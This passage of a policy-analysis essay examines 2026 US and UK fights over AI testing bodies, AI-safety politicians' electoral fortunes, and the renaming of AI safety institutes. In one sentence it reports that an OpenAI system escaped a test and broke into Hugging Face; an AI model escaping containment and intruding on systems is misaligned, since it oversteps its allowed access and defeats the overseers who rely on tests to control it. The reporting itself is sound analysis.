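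The security side had a serious argument, because the NSA employs many of the government's best hackers and codebreakers and was already testing Mythos. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" to deny the agency early access to such models, though he also thought the Commerce Department should have a role. Lawfare also said the proposal made a lot of sense, given the intelligence agencies' expertise, but noted that the Commerce Department's centre had a head start.

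The centre and the security agencies were already working together without a new building. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group that brought the centre together with experts from the NSA and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security to test models for national security risks.

### June: the order and the halt

Trump postponed the order in May, hours before he was due to sign it. CyberScoop reported that the draft would have given agencies 90 days to test new models. The version he signed on 2 June asks companies to offer access voluntarily, for up to 30 days before release.

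The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* put security bodies in charge of the most sensitive work, though it did not create the proposed intelligence centre. It gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a secret process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The Commerce Department, acting through the head of NIST, is only one of those they must consult. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the director of the NSA makes the final decision on which models the process covers.

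The order gave these agencies responsibility but no money, since only Congress can appropriate funds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order directed officials to identify federal grants for research on using AI to find software flaws. It also directed the Treasury, Cairncross, the NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity within 30 days.

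A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the US centre to stop publishing its reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The halt came amid fears that people could use models like Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

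Lutnick had lost ground over testing, but he quickly recovered some of it. That same month he imposed export controls on Anthropic over concerns that users could get around its models' safeguards. The controls forced the company to withdraw Mythos and Fable, the version it had released to the public. Anthropic called the action overblown, and the government later let both models return. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Lutnick had reportedly been out of favour, but this episode put him "back in the game", and he was soon leading talks on AI at the G7. He clearly gained standing by treating AI as a danger. This doesn't show that he acted for that reason, but it does show that a department outside the military and intelligence services can benefit from securitization.

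Cairncross and Bessent, the supposed winners, had meanwhile fallen out. Axios' sources said Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent's side thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough.

### What the centre could still publish

Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, on 26 June. He asked them to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible, arguing that open findings help everyone who tests AI. He also noted that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

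The centre did publish some results that summer. CAISI (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it finished assessing on 8 July, was probably the most capable model with freely downloadable weights when it was released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed later that month and covered another Chinese model. Both reports included findings on what the models could do in cyberattacks.

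However, the centre stopped publishing some less sensitive findings. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained to Lutnick on 13 August that it no longer released results on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship. Trump's AI plan had told the centre to study these and to publish evaluations where appropriate. Khanna also asked Lutnick to justify the removal of the centre's directors, the deletion of its testing agreements and the blocking of its reports.

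The centre published the cyber results but not the ones on propaganda. Officials who mainly wanted to keep dangerous information from attackers would more naturally have done the opposite. Anyone could download these models and test them, so a short summary of their hacking skills gave little away, and the centre may have dropped the propaganda tests for lack of staff. But secrecy alone doesn't explain the pattern well. Reports on the strength of Chinese models also help the administration argue that it is in a race.

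Both letters defended the centre partly as a way to compete in that race. Budd praised it for exposing security flaws in models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, and Khanna thought it was risky to leave the centre without a leader while Chinese models were improving so fast. Even the lawmakers who wanted more openness used national security arguments for it.

### July to November: closer to the White House

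Fall left in July after about three months. MeriTalk says he resigned, but Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House had ousted him too. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director.

Gold reports that by late August the White House had told the centre to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies. Some officials wanted to send the testing through the NSA. Others replied that only the centre had the right staff, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work.

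*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 12 October 2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The White House and Commerce Department officials who commented each had a reason to make the other side look difficult. The White House official blamed problems coordinating with Commerce. The senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around April, before the fight over the intelligence centre became public.

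That month Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar". Clayton had not acquired the testing centre that Cairncross proposed in May, but he now had the job of coordinating all the government's work on AI. The stated aim was to keep the country's lead in AI, so this gain came more from competition over the technology than from concern about its dangers.

In November, ABC News reported that the centre had an informal line to a White House office, citing two former officials who wanted to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

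### Budgets, control or secrecy

Money is a poor explanation for this contest. The centre's grant had stayed at $10 million for three years, a trivial sum for the Treasury or the NSA. In July Kratsios told a House hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports. If Lutnick had invited him to co-manage the centre, he may have been seeking a larger budget to oversee. He may also have meant only what he said, that the government struggles to hire people who could earn far more in industry.

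The proposed intelligence centre would have cost much more, and it is the episode that best fits Niskanen's theory of budget-seeking officials. But the idea came from a White House office, and no public evidence shows that the intelligence agencies asked for it.

The small size of the US centre may also have left it exposed. Brito and Watkins describe the B-70, a bomber that had a major part of its production in the states of 70 of the 96 senators. When Eisenhower cut its funding, Congress fought back. The US centre is a testing unit with about 30 staff and no factories, so senators have no manufacturing jobs in their states to protect by defending it.

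Some of the work did need to be secret. A detailed report on how a model breaks into a network would help people who want to copy the attack. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that only the government can properly test whether models know classified information and might leak it. The danger was also real. In July, weeks after the halt, OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face.

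But the need for secrecy explains only part of what the White House did. Adler considered the centre essential for this sort of testing, and its staff can already work in classified settings. The notice about Google, Microsoft and xAI contained nothing dangerous and had already been public for several days. Keeping the centre's staff out of government meetings doesn't protect secrets from foreign spies either.

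The length of the halt is also hard to justify. The secret testing process was due by 1 August, 60 days after Trump signed the order, yet ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing. The official reason will be much more credible if the centre starts issuing unclassified summaries once the new process is working. A delay in setting up that process could also explain the halt so far.

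A desire for control fits more of the events than the other explanations do. It accounts for the deleted notice, the missed meetings, the removal of Burns and the transfer of staff. One respectable reason to want control is that companies need to know whom to deal with when half a dozen offices are asking for their models. But that argument supports putting one office in charge, and the centre could have been that office.

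The officials who sought control were mostly political appointees close to the president. Dunleavy's theory of bureau-shaping holds that senior officials seek prestigious work near the centre of power. This describes what the appointees were competing for, though Dunleavy had career civil servants in mind. An appointee who may be gone in a year has less reason than a career civil servant to build up an agency, and more reason to become the person the president consults.

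These officials also gained control while telling the public less about the danger. Only the president and a few of his advisers had to accept the case for secrecy, whereas critics of threat inflation usually imagine a public campaign to frighten voters. Outsiders can't easily check a private briefing for exaggeration.

Early testing could also help the NSA spy, since the agency breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones. Himes described advanced models as "hacking tools" that the agency ought to have. If a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, the NSA could tell the manufacturer, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. A civilian tester doesn't have that reason for secrecy. The order's rule that the NSA's director decides when to share assessments therefore matters even if nobody at the agency wants a larger budget or has exaggerated anything.

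## Did voters reward politicians who campaigned on AI risk?

While the officials who fought over AI testing in Washington had to convince the president and a few people around him, Scott Wiener and Alex Bores had to convince voters. Both wrote AI safety bills as state legislators, and in 2026 both ran for open, safely Democratic seats in Congress. Wiener won and Bores came a close second. Both races involved many other issues, so neither result is good evidence that voters reward warnings about AI. Bores's race does show that such warnings can attract a great deal of money for and against a candidate.

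### Many people worry about AI, but few vote on it

In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in August 2023. It was 50% in June 2025, when 10% were more excited than concerned. Republicans and Democrats gave almost identical answers in 2025. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, 61% agreed that AI threatens humanity's future.

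AI had little salience, meaning that voters gave it little weight when they chose a candidate. In those years, when Gallup regularly asked Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, typically only about 1% or fewer named anything related to advancing technology, far fewer than named the economy or immigration.

These results are compatible. People can tell a pollster that AI worries them without giving anything up, but a voter who chooses a candidate because of AI may have to pass over one who is better on health care. People also worry about different aspects of AI, so a candidate who talks about humans losing control of it may not appeal to a voter who fears for her job.

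The number of votes a candidate gains by warning about AI depends on how many people vote on the issue as well as how many worry about it. Suppose 100,000 people vote, 60% of them worry about AI, and one in 100 of the worried backs a candidate because of his warnings. That makes 600 voters. If half of them would have supported him anyway, he gains 300 votes. If one in ten of the worried backs him for that reason, and half of those would have supported him anyway, he gains 3,000.

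But his rivals can also read polls, and once the issue is worth 3,000 votes, they have a reason to promise much the same. Voters who can't tell the candidates apart on AI will then choose on something else. The politician who stands to gain most is probably one who took the position early enough for voters to remember it, or whose rivals can't copy it without upsetting their donors.

When most voters care little about an issue, a small group that cares intensely can outweigh them. For example, large majorities of Americans have long supported background checks on gun buyers, but many opponents of gun control vote and donate on that issue alone. An AI company may similarly care more about one state law than most of the state's voters do.

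By 2026 AI had apparently become a more prominent issue. NPR's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026) listed big technology companies' role in elections among the party's most divisive issues, along with Israel and generational change. In Britain, Burnham said he was surprised by how fast the issue had grown since July. But journalists and prime ministers follow AI more closely than most voters do. Their remarks show that AI had become a bigger subject in politics, which can happen without many people changing their votes.

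The politicians who took up the issue faced voters at very different times:

| Politician | Main AI proposal | Latest election | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley, Republican | Licences for advanced AI, September 2023 | Senate, Missouri, November 2024 | 55.6% |
| Scott Wiener, Democrat | SB 1047, February 2024; SB 53, 2025 | House, San Francisco, November 2026 | 55.5% when his opponent conceded |
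| Alex Bores, Democrat | RAISE Act, 2025 | House primary, Manhattan, June 2026 | 34.9%, second of eight |
| Bernie Sanders, independent | Ban on superintelligence, September 2026 | Senate, Vermont, November 2024 | 63% |
| Andy Burnham, Labour | G20 accord, November 2026 | None since his warning | – |

### Alex Bores and the AI companies' money

Bores's race is the best test, because he made AI regulation a large part of his campaign. He has a master's degree in computer science and worked for the data company Palantir before winning a seat in the New York State Assembly in 2022. His platform that year included affordability and renewable energy. He then co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul weakened it considerably before signing it that December.

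The timing makes it less likely that Bores wrote the RAISE Act to get into Congress. Jerry Nadler, who had represented the Manhattan district for decades, announced his retirement in September 2025, three months after the act passed, and Bores entered the race in October. He may always have hoped for higher office, but he couldn't have known when he took up AI that this seat would be open.

His position quickly made him an early target of Leading the Future, a political committee that AI investors and executives had set up in 2025. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that the committee had spent $7.6 million against him through a subsidiary. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The committee says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the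 lead.

Less than three weeks before the primary, Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, described a bipartisan House proposal by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan to override state AI laws for three years. A company that expects federal rules to replace state ones has good reason to stop other states from copying New York in the meantime. Bores complained that the spending would frighten legislators elsewhere. That was probably its main purpose, since one new House member could do little to the industry by himself.

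Then other parts of the industry backed Bores. Brown and colleagues found that groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million on his behalf, and that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million. Bores's own campaign had raised only $3.7 million by early June. Outside groups on both sides spent at least $17.6 million in total, or more than $160 for every vote cast.

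Anthropic's share of this is harder to determine. The company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose allied political committee supported Bores, but said the group could not use the money for federal elections. Still, a group that has $20 million for its other work can more easily ask other donors to pay for campaigns. Anthropic may support AI rules because it believes in them or because it expects them to burden its competitors more than itself, and a candidate who accepts such help can't easily show voters which motive is behind it.

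Critics of politicians tend to overlook that a warning about AI that wins few votes can still bring in millions of dollars from people who agree with it. But the main groups spending on Bores's race didn't exist when he began work on the RAISE Act, so their money can't be why he wrote it. It could influence the next state legislator who considers a similar bill.

### Why Bores lost

Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, won the primary on 23 June, as CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) reported. He received 41,940 votes, or 38.9%, and Bores received 37,637, or 34.9%. Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead. That is about 2% of everyone who voted, so even an issue that mattered to few voters could have decided the race, as could many other things.

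Lasher had the support of Nadler, Hochul and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. He also had a base on the Upper West Side, which he won comfortably, and he did surprisingly well on the Upper East Side, where Bores lives. Bores did best in the younger parts of the district. Young people may care more about AI, but they may also have been less impressed by endorsements from older politicians.

Bores and Lasher disagreed about very little, and in an interview with The New Yorker, Bores couldn't name a policy on which they differed. Voters who worried about AI therefore had no obvious reason to fear Lasher, except that the industry had attacked only Bores. Bores tried to use the attacks, arguing that a vote for his opponents was a vote for unregulated AI.

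Brown and colleagues quoted a researcher who saw the primary as reflecting a divide between supporters and opponents of regulation, but that description fits the donors better than the candidates.

The polls don't show a clear effect of the money either. GQR's polls put Bores at 11% around the start of March and 26% in mid-May, but over the same period Lasher rose from 11% to 23% without making AI his main subject. In two polls by Hart Research, Bores rose by two points between March and May, while Lasher rose by six. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, fell in both firms' polls, so Bores and Lasher may have gained mostly from his decline.

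Emerson College's poll in mid-May had Lasher at 22%, Bores at 20% and nearly a third of voters undecided. By election day, Lasher had gained 17 points and Bores 15. Bores would hardly have gained so much if the attacks had ruined his campaign, though he would probably have gained more than Lasher if his wealthy supporters had made the difference. The two sides' spending may also have largely cancelled out, but we can't tell from polls taken only while both were spending.

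Advertising may matter more in this kind of election. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact had an average effect of about zero on voters' choices in general elections. It found larger effects in primaries, where voters can't simply follow their party. A crowded primary in a safe seat is therefore a sensible place for AI donors to spend money if they want to influence Congress. But money doesn't guarantee votes even there. The lawyer George Conway had spent $5.7 million by early June, more than any other candidate's own campaign, and received 6.1% of the vote.

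The support may even have hurt Bores. Lasher and Schlossberg attacked him over Larsen's money and said he would be a puppet of the cryptocurrency industry. His work for Palantir was also awkward, because he was campaigning against the immigration enforcement agency ICE, a Palantir customer. He said he had left the company over its ICE contract. AI had made him well known nationally, but by February only 12% of the contributions to his campaign had come from inside the district.

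The DNC (2026), the Democratic Party's national committee, attributed the results to voters' support for candidates who focused on lowering costs and protecting health care. A party committee has reason to name the themes it wants to campaign on in November, so this is weak evidence of what voters were thinking. Nearby districts offer better evidence. NPR reported that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had endorsed three left-wing candidates in other House primaries, and that all three won, two of them against sitting members. The three had criticised Israel and promised ambitious economic policies. Voters in the city were willing to reject candidates whom party leaders preferred, but most voters in Bores's district didn't do so over AI.

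Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted. His defeat may deter cautious legislators, since he wrote an AI law and faced millions of dollars in attacks. Others may be less deterred because he rose from 9% in an early February poll to within four points of winning, and supporters outspent the committee that attacked him.

### Scott Wiener and San Francisco

Wiener took up AI before Bores did, and at greater risk to his support at home. In February 2024 he introduced SB 1047, a bill in the California Senate that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. The bill was an unlikely way to seek easy votes or donations. San Francisco, which he represents, is home to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the technology industry supplied 15.4% of the roughly $1.1 million he raised for his 2020 re-election campaign,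 second only to real estate.

He had another reason to be cautious, because since 2023 he had been openly preparing to run for the House seat of Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, whenever she retired. Pelosi publicly opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month.

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. SB 1047 had already brought Wiener plenty of publicity, so his decision to try again suggests that he wanted a law.

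It was also typical of Wiener, whose bills to let developers build more homes near public transport failed repeatedly from 2018 until he succeeded in 2025. This record makes it less likely that he chose AI just because it was new, but it also means voters knew him for many other things.

In November 2026 Scott Wiener won the first open race for San Francisco's House seat in nearly four decades, according to KQED's *Scott Wiener Leads in San Francisco Congressional Race to Succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). He beat Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors whom Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Wiener led 55.5% to 44.5% when Chan conceded on 4 November, with votes still to be counted (Zhou and Rivano Barros, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*, 2026).

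Wiener's position on AI didn't stop him from winning in the city where the companies are based, which is some evidence against the view that regulating AI ends careers. The result is much weaker evidence that AI won him the seat. Housing was another obvious reason to vote for or against him. One of his earlier laws led to the approval of more than 18,000 homes in three years, in a state where many people can't afford one. He had also written a law against masked federal agents, which put him in open conflict with the Trump administration and is unlikely to have hurt him in San Francisco.

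Foreign policy also mattered. In its headline for *Scott Wiener to take over Nancy Pelosi's House seat*, The Jerusalem Post said both candidates had attacked Israel. In June, protesters had forced Wiener to leave the city's Trans March over his views on Israel. A voter could easily have chosen between Wiener and Chan without thinking about AI.

Comparing Wiener with Bores doesn't isolate the effect of AI as an issue either. Each had written his state's best-known AI safety law, and each faced an opponent endorsed by the retiring member. But Wiener had held elected office in the city since 2011 and had one opponent in November, while Bores had been in office for three years and had seven opponents. Experience and the size of the field could explain the different results even if the AI issue changed no votes in either race.

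Researchers could get a better answer from an experiment that shows voters two imaginary candidates, with views on AI, housing and Israel assigned at random, and asks which one they would choose. Because the views are random, any average difference in support between candidates who warn about AI and those who don't would come from the warning. The experiment would measure how the position itself affects voters' choices, but not the effect of the money it attracts, which may have mattered more to Bores.

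### Sanders, Casar and Hawley

Other politicians who have taken up AI risk had less to fear from voters. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI far more capable than people and pause the development of advanced systems. The bill has not become law, and Reason magazine attacked it as far too broad in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

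Sanders won his last election in 2024 with 63% of the vote. He doesn't face another until 2030, when he will be 89, so a wish for re-election doesn't explain the bill well. He could still want influence over his party or, as Sunak probably did, a place in history. AI also fits what he has argued for decades about billionaires and workers. His followers may well have supported him on AI because they already trusted him on wages.

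Sanders and Casar's bill came late compared with Wiener's and Bores's work. By September, after the summer's security incidents, other governments were calling for controls, so the cause wasn't obscure. But the bill was still much stronger than anything the leading AI companies wanted, and it proposed a ban that might stop products people use every day, which is harder to back than a popular worry.

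Casar was up for election that November, but in a safely Democratic part of Texas, where the primary usually decides the winner. Texas held its primaries in March, six months before he introduced the bill, so his voters had little chance to reward or punish him for it.

Casar may gain more inside Congress, where Democrats will take over the majority in January (Dille 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). He chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus and has said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, will be a priority. A member of the majority who already has a bill can ask for hearings and bargain over other people's bills, even if his own never passes. Chamber of Progress, the technology industry coalition that Dille writes about, also wants Congress to set AI safety standards, though presumably weaker ones. Wiener will also have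 more influence in the majority, including over any attempt to override the California law he wrote.

In September 2023, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced AI. In 2025 they introduced a bill requiring government testing before release. Hawley has also warned about lost jobs and about chatbots that harm children. These positions put him at odds with Trump and with the donors who want fewer rules.

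Hawley won re-election in Missouri in 2024 with 55.6% of the vote, up from 51.4% in 2018. Trump won the state on the same day with 58.5%. If Hawley's work on AI had been a big advantage, he might have run ahead of Trump instead of about three points behind, so a large gain seems unlikely. The comparison is rough and doesn't prove the issue hurt him, because abortion and much else also separated the two races.

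Hawley's opposition to blocking state AI laws had more support than it first seemed to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a block from a budget bill, so his vote couldn't set him apart with the public. Commentators often mention him as a possible presidential candidate. A national campaign would give him more reason to keep talking about AI, because many Republican voters worry about it and few Republican leaders had made it their subject.

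### Andy Burnham's warning

Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the issue had grown unbelievably fast since July, so by his own account he can't claim to have taken it up when nobody cared. But almost any prime minister would have paid attention to it by then.

He was interested in the subject before the institute sent its letter, which was dated 29 November. The Straits Times reported that he had spoken to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. He was either already working on the subject or knew what the institute was about to tell him.

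A cyberattack had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline the week before, and Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. Because the ministry pays pensions, an attack on it can make AI risk matter to people who have never thought about superintelligence. Burnham also told MPs that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The National Cyber Security Centre had said that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, and the Bank of England had also raised concerns about advanced AI.

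This kind of salience is dangerous for a leader in office. An opposition politician can warn about AI and blame the government when something breaks, but Burnham leads the government. If a serious attack happens, a public warning will let him say that he took the threat seriously, but it will also lead people to ask what he did about it. He may therefore have warned partly to avoid blame. That motive would give him a reason to speak whether or not he expected to win votes, and it gets stronger as evidence of the danger grows.

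The principles he set out for his planned agreement among the G20, a group of large economies, include human control, openness, independent checks on how companies develop AI, and sharing AI's benefits. He told MPs that the picture was not "all doom". He acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, so people can reasonably judge him on what he does before then.

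He has given up little for the plan so far. Like the Bletchley summit, it attracts attention without immediately restricting British companies. Making independent checks compulsory would be harder, because the companies could resist and some governments might refuse to sign. A bill in Parliament before the summit would be better evidence of how much he is willing to give up.

Voters have had no chance to reward him yet, and he needn't call a general election until 2029. Even then, AI's effect on the vote will be hard to separate from that of the economy, the health service and other events under his government. If AI systems cause serious damage before the election, his warning may look wise, but voters may still reject him for failing to prevent the damage.

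## What the move away from the word "safety" shows

Burnham warned about losing control of AI on the advice of an institute that had dropped "safety" from its name in February 2025. The US centre dropped the word four months after the British one, and the hosts of the summits that followed Bletchley had dropped it earlier still. Critics who think public bodies benefit from fear need to explain these changes, because such bodies would presumably keep a word that kept people worried. The critics might answer that the bodies found a word that served them better, or governments may have begun to gain more from calming people than from alarming them.

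### How the names changed

| Date | Old name | New name | Who chose it | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea and Britain | Innovation and inclusion belonged on the agenda too |
| February 2025 | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | France | Practical results on a wider range of subjects |
| 14 February 2025 | AI Safety Institute (UK) | AI Security Institute | Peter Kyle, technology secretary | A focus on serious risks to security |
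| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Fewer limits on innovators |
| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Its members | A focus on the science of measuring AI |
| February 2026 | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit | India | Practical benefits, especially for developing countries |
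| By 30 September 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Commerce Department, after an order from Trump | "Artificial" undersold the technology |
| 13 November 2026 | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (Pentagon) | Super Intelligence Office | Pentagon, after the same order | The same |

Politicians were already choosing names without the word "safety" before Trump returned to the White House. France was calling its summit the AI Action Summit before the American election of November 2024. A congressional committee had also approved a bipartisan bill by Jay Obernolte that, as Axios notes, would have created a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability". Some governments kept the word. India announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025, a year before it hosted the Impact summit, and Australia announced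 one in November 2025.

The sharpest break came in Paris on 11 February 2025, when the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the AI Action Summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that the British government cited concerns about global governance and national security.

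Three days after Vance's speech, Kyle announced the AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He added that it matched what the public expected of such a body. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also gave an economic reason: the institute would raise public confidence in AI, which would lead people to use it more.

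Lutnick took "safety" out of the US centre's name that June. He complained about censorship and regulations, and promised that such standards would no longer hold innovators back. The centre would still check that commercial AI systems were secure. India's summit in New Delhi the following February still had a working group on safe and trusted AI, although the word "safety" was no longer in the summit's title.

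Trump objected to a different word, "artificial". In July 2025 he said he couldn't stand it because the technology was "pure genius", according to Hendrix's *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (2026). He suggested "supreme intelligence" that December, opened an online poll in September 2026, and announced "Super Intelligence" at the United Nations three days later. The order he signed the following week, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), requires the executive branch to use "SI" instead of "AI".

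The order covers the same systems as before. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines the new term by pointing to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

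Agencies quickly adopted the term "super intelligence". By the next afternoon, NIST had retitled a nine-year-old web page about AI *Super intelligence* (2017). DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that the State Department extended the term to emails, speeches and job titles but left legal language unchanged. Dinner (2026) found in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* that NASA's leaders were pressing staff to hurry.

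The Pentagon's office exists to supply soldiers with AI and never depended on fear of the technology. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes the office's head, Cameron Stanley, who explained the new name by saying the office had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". Trump's order applied to this office, NASA and the AI testers, so the 2026 renamings show that an agency may have little say over its own name, but they reveal little about agencies that depend on warnings.

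### Would an agency that lives on fear give up "safety"?

The British renaming seems to support those who doubt that agencies benefit from fear. The word "safety" was very useful for an ambitious institute because it covered both biased software and human extinction. If one danger turned out to be small, the staff could move to another without changing the institute's name. Niskanen's official always wants to grow, and so should have defended this whole remit. Instead, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, publicly supported the change, which put bias outside the institute's focus.

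But "security" is also an alarming word. Kyle illustrated it with weapons, cyberattacks and the sexual abuse of children. Few members of Parliament will oppose research that helps to catch people who make images of child abuse, whereas research on bias has many political opponents. If the institute wanted to frighten ministers into funding it, it may have replaced a broad, disputed subject with narrower ones that nearly everyone thinks are worth funding. The new word also makes it easier to treat AI as a security threat, and so to justify secrecy.

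The American name of June 2025 is better evidence against the budget theory, because "standards" and "innovation" don't suggest danger. But Lutnick chose it, not the centre. Kyle likewise told Parliament, in a written statement headed "AI Security Institute", that "I am renaming" the body. Officials who accept a name chosen by a politician may still care about their budgets. Outsiders can't tell what the officials wanted without knowing whether they suggested the change, fought it or were simply told about it. Hogarth's support doesn't settle this, since the chair of a government body could hardly have criticised its new name in the minister's own press release.

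The renamings are evidence against the bargaining power that bureaus have in Niskanen's model, because a body that can't keep its own name probably can't dictate its budget.

### Selling the same tests under a better name

A defender of the budget theory can reply that officials always aimed to win the grant, not to spread fear. On this view, they describe their work in whatever terms the sponsor values and change those terms when the sponsor changes.

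With the numbers used for Niskanen's model, where each test costs 60, the institute could get a larger budget by renaming its work, without lying about what any test found. Suppose the minister would value the first test at about 90 if the institute called it safety research, and at about 110 if it called the same test security research. The institute could then get 1,800 for 30 tests by talking about safety, or 3,000 for 50 tests by talking about security.

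Britain and the United States each renamed their AI safety institute within eight months of a change of government. Sunak and Biden had wanted to lead on AI safety, and their institutes had "safety" in the name. Keir Starmer's government wanted growth and national security, and said the renamed institute would help with both. Trump's administration wanted innovation and fewer rules, and it turned the American institute into a centre with "innovation" in its name.

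Hogarth also said that the institute's focus had been on security "from the start". This may have been largely true, because the institute had tested from early on how useful models were for cyberattacks and weapons, but an official who wanted to please a new sponsor would also describe the past this way.

The new names brought no obvious reward, however. The UK institute's planned grant didn't grow until October 2026, and the US centre's stayed at $10 million. A more agreeable name may have saved either body from a cut, particularly in Washington, where the administration was shrinking other agencies, but nobody outside government can check this.

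A deeper problem is that Kyle, the institute's sponsor, chose the name himself. He already knew what the institute did, so the word "security" wouldn't have misled him. If he chose it to persuade somebody, it was more likely Parliament, voters, investors or the new administration in Washington. Ministers also have to justify their spending, often to people who don't share their priorities.

### When calm pays better than alarm

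Kyle had plenty to gain from sounding less worried. He called AI "a technology we need to supercharge, not suppress". On the day he renamed the institute, he announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services, and the government said it would seek similar agreements with other companies. The institute tests Anthropic's models, so a damaging result could now embarrass one of the government's partners. A separate unit handled the agreement, and Anthropic's chief executive promised to keep working with the institute. Khlaaf, who criticised the renaming at the time, thought evaluators needed to be insulated from industry partnerships altogether.

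Good relations with Washington were another possible gain. Meyer interpreted the renaming as part of a British strategy of falling into line with Trump. Vance's speech three days before the renaming probably didn't cause it, because that left very little time to agree on a new name, a new team and a partnership with the Home Office. But Trump had won the election three months earlier and had revoked Biden's AI order in January, so British officials could already guess his views.

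Kyle may also have had American readers in mind when he promised that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. By his own account, its work had never centred on that subject. Ministers don't usually rule out work that nobody is doing unless someone suspects them of doing it, and Lutnick's complaint about censorship suggests that the suspicion may have come from American officials.

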